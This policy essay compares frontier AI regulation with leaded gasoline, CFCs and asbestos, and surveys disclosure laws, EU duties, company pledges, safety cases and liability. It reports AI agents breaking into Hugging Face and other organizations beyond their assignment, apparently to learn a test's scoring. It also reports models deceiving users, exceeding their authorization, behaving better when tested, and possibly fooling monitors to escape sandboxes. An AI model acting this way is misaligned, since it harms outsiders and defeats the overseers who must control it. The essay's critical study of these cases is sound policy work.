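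This is a strong objection to putting those estimates into the formula *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is the end of humanity, the threshold for acting is so close to zero that almost any guess exceeds it, and the formula would justify almost any restriction. But the objection doesn't show who should carry the burden of proof when nobody can defend a number. It is also weaker against SB 1047, which Wiener wrote was about weapons and cyberattacks. For those risks, tests and past attacks supply some of the missing evidence.

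In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but want a stronger justification for it, particularly where a less restrictive measure would do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, also published by the Institute, they made reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy and warned that drastic measures against superintelligent AI could make matters worse.

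In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register models, report incidents and let outsiders assess the risks. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing evidence.

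They also think the existing evidence is lopsided. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company changed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to write down hazards, because a court might later see what they wrote. A clean record can also be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the arithmetic used for the 1926 study of leaded gasoline, nine successes are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 28 percent per flight.

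Other parts of Casper and colleagues' case are weaker. They compare a sentence from the House Democrats with similar ones from a doctor who testified for delay on tobacco in 1965 and a physicist who opposed action on climate change in 1990. But a nearly identical sentence in Lofgren's letter concerns only limits on openly released models, and she relied there on a federal report that had just recommended monitoring instead. Honest and dishonest people can both ask for more evidence. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the researchers' article did not list. Readers should have known this, but it doesn't refute the researchers' argument. The newsletter Transformer noticed that many of those suddenly calling for "evidence-based policy" were critics of SB 1047, but that doesn't refute the argument either.

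Casper and colleagues are most convincing on disclosure, where their opponents largely agree with them. The 17 researchers suggested a registry of capable models and wanted harmful incidents reported. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) found no sound evidentiary basis for the core of SB 1047 but welcomed its public reporting requirements. Most of the disagreement was therefore about duties to prevent harm and liability for failing to prevent it.

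After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The group included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was one of the 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which came out of that work, defines evidence to include prediction, modeling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as observed harm. By that definition, the 1975 forecasts of ozone loss were evidence, and the absence of mass casualties is not a sufficient reason to do nothing. The experts also warned that early choices about a technology are hard to undo later.

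The International AI Safety Report, a review by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma", a term its 2026 edition keeps. Governments risk adopting useless or needless rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait, which are the false positive and the false negative again. They have more options than the word "dilemma" suggests, because they can also impose a cheap or temporary rule while they learn, as the American task force on CFCs proposed in 1975.

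### Eight features compared

| Feature | Leaded gasoline | CFCs | Asbestos | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard known in advance | Yes, lead was a known poison | No, until 1974 | Partly, from 1898 | Partly |
| Basis of the warning | Poisoned workers, old knowledge of lead | Chemical theory | Sick workers | Forecasts, tests, some incidents |
| Delay before harm shows | Years | Decades | Often decades | Days to years |
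| Can it be undone? | Lead in the body falls, lost IQ does not return | Ozone recovers over a century or so | No | Yes for a hosted model, no for a published one |
| Who holds the data | Makers, until the 1960s | Many scientists, makers for production figures | Makers, inspectors, unions | Mostly makers before release |
| Producers | Very few | About 20 | Many | Few at the frontier, many behind |
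| Substitutes | Several, mostly costlier | Easy for sprays, hard for refrigerators | Good for many uses | Older or narrower models |
| Benefits | Cheap anti-knock fuel | From hairspray to refrigeration | Insulation, pipes, brakes | Possibly very large |

The warnings about lead and asbestos began with people who had already been harmed. AI has also harmed people, through scams, fake intimate images and biased decisions, and regulating those harms doesn't require a theory that predicts them. But the catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed are mostly predictions.

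A proof-of-harm rule is less dangerous for AI accidents and attacks whose harm can be proved quickly than it was for lead. Under the Kehoe rule, Ethyl gained from every year that lead took to show its effects, but the owner of a hacked server may know within days. This advantage depends on small accidents coming before large ones, because the rule fails completely if the first clear proof is a catastrophe.

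AI models also change much faster than chemicals. Tetraethyl lead was the same compound in 1925 and 1975, so 50 years of studies all applied to it. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a test of one model is only partial evidence about the next, which makes both safety and harm harder to prove. Unlike chemicals, models can also increasingly tell a test from real use and may behave better in the test, according to the 2026 edition of Bengio's report.

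A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that California's limits were futile because models published elsewhere would reach the state through the internet. That is also a reason to demand strong evidence before publication, since a published model can be as hard to remove as CFCs in the stratosphere.

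Control of evidence resembles the lead case most closely, because before release outsiders can examine a model only if its developer lets them. After release they can query it, but many developers' terms of service forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and a serious test of misuse requires such attempts.

The three products also hurt people in ordinary use, while much of the predicted harm from AI depends on criminal misuse. NetChoice wanted laws that punish people who misuse AI, and Lofgren wanted tighter control of the physical tools for making weapons. These measures would reduce some risks whatever happens to AI, but they would not address damage that nobody asked an AI system to cause.

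When a government delays a new model, people still have the previous one, so they lose only the difference in value between the two for as long as the delay lasts. If the new model is worth $10 billion a year more than the old one, a three-month delay costs $2.5 billion. That delay is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 1 percent, assuming a dangerous model would do $250 billion of damage and three months of testing would catch the danger. With a permanent ban on further progress, people would lose far more, possibly including medicines and discoveries that nobody can yet value. The benefits of AI are therefore a much better argument against a ban than against a delay.

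### Why CFCs fit better than lead

The 1925 dispute over leaded gasoline was about the dose, and doctors could have settled much of it by studying the people who handled the fuel. The harm from CFCs was still a prediction in 1974, so no study of people could have settled that dispute. An AI catastrophe is also a predicted harm, so a regulator who requires observed harm before acting is choosing to wait until the catastrophe happens.

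International competition mattered more for CFCs than for leaded gasoline, and American CFC producers wanted a treaty that would also bind their European rivals. Lofgren and Eshoo raised a similar concern in opposing SB 1047, warning that America's lead over China in AI was not guaranteed. The history of CFCs suggests that one country's rules can help bring about an international agreement, but the United States was then the largest market and its main rivals were allies.

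CFCs are a poor precedent for frontier AI in one important respect, because the science of AI risk is clearly much less settled than the chemistry of chlorine was. Molina and Rowland had a theory whose steps other chemists could check in a laboratory, and it predicted quantities that instruments could measure. By Narayanan and Kapoor's test, it justified a calculation. Even so, official forecasts of ozone loss between 1975 and 1983 ranged from 2 to 16 percent, a factor of eight. In the 2022 tournament, estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of nearly 50 within the middle half of the AI experts alone. The two ranges are only loosely comparable, because one is of ozone loss and the other of probabilities, but Wright's court would probably have called some of the extinction estimates "hunches".

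The CFC case also shows the risk of starting with rules that are easy to adopt. The 1978 ban on CFC spray cans dealt with the easy half of the problem and removed much of the public pressure to deal with the rest. Disclosure rules for AI could have the same effect if legislators stop there.

### The man with the red flag

People remember leaded gasoline, CFCs and asbestos because the warnings about them proved right, so it is useful to compare them with a case of overregulation. Lindsey's example is the British Locomotive Act of 1865. Steam engines weighing up to 14 tons had begun to use country roads, and some were nine feet wide on twelve-foot roads. Parliament required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, and limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Railways and operators of horse-drawn carriages had lobbied for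 strict limits.

The law applied to every vehicle that moved by "any other than animal power", so in the 1890s a one-ton motor car came under rules written for machines many times its weight. Parliament repealed the restrictions in 1896 and raised the limit to 14 miles an hour. Critics have blamed the law ever since for the loss of Britain's early lead in the car industry. Lindsey reports this view but says in a footnote that proving it is beyond his scope.

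The law probably did less damage than the popular story suggests. Lindsey describes a three-decade delay, but the German inventors Carl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler did not introduce the internal combustion engine to the public until the 1880s, so the law could not have held back the modern car for much more than ten years. Germany and France may also have had other advantages.

Parliament was responding to fatal accidents that members described, so a demand for observed harm would not have stopped the law. The problem was that the rule prescribed one precaution for all vehicles and stayed in place when the vehicles changed. It also gave a carmaker no way to show that a lighter machine with good brakes was safe, which a proof-of-safety rule would have done. As a precedent for AI, the case is therefore a good argument against detailed, fixed requirements for a fast-changing technology, but it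 does little to support the view that developers shouldn't have to produce evidence. Lindsey himself wants lawmakers to avoid rules rooted in fear of the worst outcome and also to make sure that "safety is demonstrated before harm occurs". Those two aims are hard to reconcile unless the rule lets the evidence change the restrictions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on August 26. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated. About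 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

The incident shows that harm from AI systems acting without permission is not entirely theoretical. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so punishing a misuser would not have helped. A developer also may not be the first to notice what its systems are doing, since Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI identified the attackers.

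More than one company has had this problem. Two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The incident doesn't show that a mass-casualty attack is likely. Nobody has reported any deaths or injuries from it, and the agents were taking a test that rewarded hacking, so their behavior may be a poor guide to how a model acts when a customer uses it for ordinary work. A single incident also can't show how often such behavior occurs, but the UK's AI Security Institute has since measured a rate in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment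 in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model. The institute had switched off the safeguards against hacking, so the figures measure what the model may do without them, not how often customers would see such attacks. They are still the kind of evidence that was missing in 1925, because a government body ran the experiment rather than the maker's own laboratory.

OpenAI could call the break-in a testing accident that has no bearing on its products, much as the lead industry dismissed the deaths at Bayway. The argument has some merit, as it did in 1925. But those who died at Bayway worked for the company, while Hugging Face was an outsider with no part in the test. A rule that applies only when a product is sold comes too late to protect outsiders from the hazards of making it.

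### When companies ask for rules

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

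AI companies that ask for regulation can be compared to DuPont, which came out in support of limits on CFCs in 1986. DuPont had a profitable replacement in prospect, whereas AI companies have no safer product that a ban would help them sell. Like DuPont, though, they have rivals who might not slow down, so common rules would appeal even to a company that cares only about profit. A company that believes its own warnings would want the same rules, so asking for them doesn't by itself reveal the motive.

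The American meatpackers may be a closer match. As Lindsey recounts, the largest firms opposed federal inspection until Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* destroyed public trust in their products in 1906. They then supported it on condition that taxpayers paid, and the resulting law weighed more heavily on small competitors. Lofgren and Eshoo feared that the few large companies covered by SB 1047 would likewise come to influence the regulator. This is a reason to look closely at what the companies propose, but not to reject inspection, which gave the government a right of entry that asbestos inspectors in Britain later used well.

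The rules companies accept once a specific bill is proposed also matter. Altman had recommended to the Senate in 2023 that powerful models require a license, as Wiener reminded Lofgren. But in August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which required no license. DuPont similarly supported a treaty in 1986 but refused in March 1988 to stop CFC production.

Voluntary promises have changed under pressure too. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI, however, paused some training after the Hugging Face attack and again in September, when it said it would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards. These pauses are more than DuPont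 did for 13 years. They resemble Ethyl's suspension of sales in 1925, which was also voluntary and ended after the first favorable report.

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Outside auditing is an improvement on the promises of 1925 and 1975, under which the makers alone judged the evidence. But if an auditor finds a hazard, the company still decides whether to stop.

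## Ways to put the burden on AI developers, and what the rules now require

At the end of 2026, no American law required AI companies to get permission before releasing a new model. Federal legislation had largely stalled, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, though Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress. Companies had written their own safety policies, California had a disclosure law in force, New York's was about to take effect, and the European Union could fine the makers of the most capable models. These policies and laws differed greatly in how much a developer had to show and who checked it. Some developers were asking for stricter rules.

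### Company promises

Since 2023 the leading developers have published safety frameworks. In these, companies name dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, choose tests to detect them, and list the safeguards they will have in place before going further with a model that has such a capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that the frameworks set conditions for halting development if the safeguards are insufficient, and that companies may update the frameworks.

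These promises are better than Kehoe's in 1925 and DuPont's in 1975 in one respect. Kehoe and DuPont didn't say who would look for the hazard, while AI developers promise to run tests themselves and name some of the warning signs in advance. But the company still judges the results. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), high-risk cases at Anthropic go to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to be independent of its shareholders. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils, and OpenAI on a Safety Advisory Group that reports to management and a board committee. OpenAI promises to "slow or stop" work on systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard, if continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. OpenAI alone decides what "sufficiently" means, as DuPont alone decided which evidence was reputable.

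A company can also rewrite its promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old wording, which is gone from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that some commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. Anthropic also turned a demanding level of protection against the theft of model weights into a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept the safeguards it already had and added Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

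It is debatable how firm the old pledge was. The person who led the revision wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and accepted that the company was responsible for this. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such pledges worthless. Both accounts can be true, since a pledge can contain an exception that few readers notice.

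Since the revision, evidence that a model is dangerous may no longer be enough to make Anthropic stop, because the company will also consider how its competitors behave. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Since 2025, OpenAI has had a similar clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. American CFC makers made much the same argument when they asked for a treaty instead of rules that bound only them. A law that covers every developer would remove this reason for continuing, at least among companies in the same country.

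Companies sometimes hold back without being forced. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it deceived users more than its predecessor did, and that it went beyond what they had authorized, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Both decisions set the companies back in a close race. But OpenAI's Sam Altman described the Astra decision as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users, so it doesn't show what a company would do with a dangerous model that its customers loved.

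### Duties to disclose and report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turns part of these promises into law. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to TensorFeed. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

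A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Nobody could have enforced Kehoe's promise this way. But the company writes the terms, and it can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not forbid a company from dropping a pledge to pause. The maximum fine is also small, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to the heaviest duties.

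A legal duty to keep published promises gives companies a reason to publish fewer of them. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a separate document for the new laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said that its main safety framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The new document covers models that the company has released and only in some cases those it uses internally. OpenAI may simply have wanted a clear text for regulators, but the stricter practices are easier to abandon if they are not in the document that the law enforces.

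New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also requires developers to have safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed that bar and brought the act close to California's.

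Both laws require the company to supply evidence but not to meet any safety standard, so it can release a model as soon as it has published the report. The laws mainly change who holds the evidence. If Ethyl had had to report every poisoning to a public office within 15 days, Grace Burnham wouldn't have needed to piece together 149 cases from company statements at a conference. A reporting duty would have done much less for children, because in 1925 nobody had measured the harm to them and Ethyl had nothing to report.

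### Outside audits

Disclosure also relies on companies to describe their own conduct, a weakness that outside audits address. Illinois's SB 315 is the state measure that adds such audits. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also provides for them, and for a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company breaking its word would be enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

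Financial auditors compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules, and AI has no equivalent. An AI auditor can therefore confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, but has little basis for judging whether those tests were enough. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. Common standards would make audits more useful, but if the audited companies write them, the industry will still decide what counts as adequate evidence.

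Independent review of AI companies is hard to secure. Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that former employees of the AI companies founded and largely staff many of the leading independent testing groups. He thinks many of these former employees probably still hold shares in the companies. The groups also depend on the companies' goodwill for access to models, so they have a strong reason not to offend them. Under the 2026 revisions, Anthropic chooses the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports and the company's trust approves the choice. This compromises independence less than the arrangement at Saranac, where the sponsors owned the asbestos research.

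Embedded evaluators work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, so they can watch training and internal use as well as finished models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with them. Their position resembles Merewether's in the British asbestos factories, except that he had a legal right of entry, while they need the company's permission. Amodei now wants a law that would give evaluators that right.

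Whatever an auditor or evaluator finds, the model can stay on sale unless the law attaches a consequence to a bad report.

### Europe's duty to reduce risk

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke bad behavior. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

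These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models on the European market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission enforces the duties and, since August 2, 2026, has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the fine could reach $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

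The act places the burden of proof differently at different stages. A developer whose model crosses the computing threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, but the model stays classified as a systemic risk unless the developer substantiates the claim. A company can show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission helped to organize. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not follow the code, and companies that don't follow it must show compliance in another adequate way. A developer that contests the classification or doesn't follow the code loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

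But the developer doesn't need approval before it sells the model. The Commission can order new safeguards because of its own evaluation only if that evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern". This standard is lower than Kehoe's actual hazard and fairly close to the significant risk that the *Ethyl* court accepted. The Commission can also demand documents, examine a model itself, and restrict or recall it. But European law mostly applies once a model reaches the market, so it may not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

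It is too early to judge how well these rules work. The Commission had been able to issue fines for only a few months by the end of 2026, and Ramakrishnan considers it unclear how effective the European system is.

Any duty to assess risk depends on tests, which may not predict how a model will behave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports an example from July 2026, in which a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

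This weakens the case for relying on a single examination before release. It doesn't favor a proof-of-harm rule, though, because a regulator who must show danger needs reliable tests as much as a developer who must show safety. The better response is to extend use gradually and collect evidence at each step, much as Henderson suggested in 1925 when he proposed trying leaded gasoline in a limited number of garages. Limited trials will still miss hazards that appear only when millions of people use a model, or when the model has far more access than it had in the trial.

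### Permission first

Under a licensing rule, the developer has to show that a model is acceptably safe before going ahead. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 that an independent body should license the developers of advanced models, but Congress did not pass such a law. Amodei's essay of November 30, 2026 revived part of the idea. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals:

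- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent tests, with government authority to block unsafe models
- evaluators embedded in companies
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before its models advance further

Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait, far shorter than the one it wants Congress to impose. This is consistent with the company's argument that it can't slow down much alone.

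The power to block a model differs from a license because the government would still have to justify stopping a release. Amodei's outline seems closer to the 1938 American drug law, which let a company start selling if the agency didn't object, than to the 1962 approval rule, although the safety thresholds would put more of the burden on the company.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligent systems become relative to people. They would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set capability threshold. This explicitly puts the burden of proof on the developer, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone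 would enforce it and what governments would do.

OpenAI's proposal to base the thresholds partly on perplexity is also a problem. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom, the figures OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. If a regulator used them to decide when a company has to prove its safeguards, the company would control the evidence for that decision.

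### How a safety case works

The safety case is the leading candidate for how a developer could show that its system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

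The company starts with a precise claim that the risk from a particular use is within a stated limit. It divides that claim into smaller ones that together would make it true, and gives evidence for each. It also has to justify the steps from the smaller claims to the main one, because even good evidence for every smaller claim isn't enough if together they don't establish the main one.

Suppose a company wants to train AI agents for a month on computers that it has cut off from the internet. It claims that there is less than a 1 percent chance that an agent attacks an outside system during that month. For that to happen, an agent must try to get out, the barrier must fail, and the monitoring must fail to stop the agent in time. The figures in this example are invented:

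| Part of the argument | Evidence | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents seldom try to get out | Records of earlier training runs | 50 serious attempts in the month |
| The barrier holds | 300 break-out attempts by the company's strongest models, none successful | Fails in up to 1% of attempts |
| Monitoring stops escapes | 300 staged escapes, all stopped | Misses up to 1% of escapes |

300 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 percent, by the arithmetic used for the 1926 study of leaded gasoline. Multiplying the two 1 percent rates gives one successful attack in 10,000 attempts. Over 50 attempts the risk is about 0.5 percent, which is below the company's limit.

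A good reviewer would question the multiplication, because it assumes that the barrier and the monitoring fail independently. An agent skilled enough to break the barrier may also be able to fool the monitor. If every agent that gets out also escapes notice, monitoring adds nothing, and the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. The same test results therefore support an estimate of 0.5 percent or 40 percent, depending on how often the two fail together, which the company has not tested. It could do so by having its strongest models try to beat the barrier and the monitor together.

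The reviewer would also ask whether the tests used a model as capable as the one that will exist at the end of the month. The choice of a 1 percent limit depends on how bad an attack would be and how much the training run is worth. Evidence can't settle that choice, so a regulator should make it, rather than the company that profits from the run.

### What OpenAI said in September 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior. It said this documentation should ideally rise to the level of safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star". So it didn't claim that it could already produce full safety cases, or that training should wait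 until it can.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's review process. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that identifies weaknesses in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the company publishes what it learns from serious incidents.

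Within the company, the veto shifts the burden of proof, because one doubtful reviewer can stop a run. At Ethyl, by contrast, the people who believed in the product decided whether a hazard was real. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI and know what a delay costs their employer. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

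OpenAI has since extended the approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before it reaches customers. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

### Two objections to proof of safety

The lead industry's objection that nobody can prove a product safe is stronger for AI. Aircraft engineers can draw on failure records from thousands of flights, while each new AI model may behave in ways that no earlier model did. OpenAI gives this as a reason safety cases for AI may not become as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. A safety case only has to show that the risk is acceptable, but developers may not be able to show even that for the worst dangers.

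If so, a licensing rule would work as a ban for as long as the science stays weak. That would be a heavy burden for a model that mostly helps people write letters, but a reasonable one for a model that might help to start an epidemic. The formula *C*/(*C* + *L*) suggests limiting the requirement to models that pass a test for a dangerous capability, and letting a developer meet it for a narrow use first, so that a hospital might get access to a model long before the public does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, Common Dreams reports. Under a permanent ban no safety case would be good enough, so a developer would have no reason to produce one.

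The other objection is that strict rules help large companies. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video startup, argued after Amodei's November essay that regulation for labs that can afford many lawyers lets incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complained that Amodei did not say who would control the officials with the power to shut a system down.

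The cost of a safety case is probably not the main barrier for startups. If the rules cover only frontier models, a startup doesn't face them until it can pay for a frontier training run, which costs far more than the safety case. The more serious worry is that a large company could get its own methods written into the rules, as the meatpackers got an inspection law that suited them. Legislators can reduce this risk by letting developers choose how to meet a safety claim, publishing the safety cases with sensitive details removed, and paying government testers well enough to disagree with the companies.

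### The five questions, rule by rule

| | Who brings the evidence | How strong it must be | Who holds it | What is allowed meanwhile | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises | The company | As strong as the company decides | The company | Everything, unless the company stops itself | People harmed, unless they win in court |
| Disclosure (SB 53, RAISE Act) | The company | No standard of safety; statements must not mislead | The company, with summaries for the public and incident reports for the state | Release after publishing a report | People harmed, unless they win in court |
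| Audits (SB 315, White House accord) | The company, checked by an auditor | Enough to show that it followed the agreed rules | The company and the auditor | Release, unless the law makes a bad audit a bar | People harmed, unless they win in court |
| EU duties | The company; the Commission if it wants to intervene | Enough to show that it assessed and reduced the risks | The company, and the Commission on request | Sale, until the Commission restricts it | People harmed, unless they win in court |
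| Licensing with a safety case | The company | Enough to persuade a regulator that the risk is acceptable | The company and the regulator | Nothing, or limited trials | The company for delays; people harmed if the regulator was wrong |

The fines in California and Europe go to governments, so they punish a company without compensating anyone. Even under a licensing system, people hurt by a model that a regulator wrongly approved depend on the courts for compensation.

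### What an injured person has to prove

According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. An injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Some states may treat AI models as products, which would bring in the stricter rules for defective goods, but no state court had clearly decided whether software counts as a product. Product rules would also miss harm that a model causes while its developer is using or testing it internally, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which negligence law covers.

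Existing negligence law rarely compensates people who lose only money or suffer only emotional distress. If an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, the customer may therefore have no claim against the developer, although a human seller who did the same would be liable. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty to take care that AI agents don't do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. A 2025 California law already stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own.

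Proving that a developer was careless is the expensive part of a lawsuit. In one pending suit, the plaintiffs allege that a chatbot confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. Plaintiffs in such a case would normally need experts to explain what the developer did wrong, and many of the best experts have ties to the industry. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model clearly malfunctions, the malfunction itself should be enough to get the case to a jury. In a bolder version, the developer would then have to prove that it had been careful.

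The milder proposal relieves the victim of the burden of production, and the bolder one moves the burden of persuasion to the company. The *Borel* court made a similar shift for asbestos when it left the manufacturers to work out how much of the harm each had caused. A good reason to do this for AI is that the developer has the training records, while the victim has only the conversation.

The threat of lawsuits can also discourage a company from looking for hazards, as it could with asbestos. Ramakrishnan finds this particularly disturbing for AI, because everyone else depends on the developers' research. A company that owes more than it can pay also has little left to lose, so it might race ahead with a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

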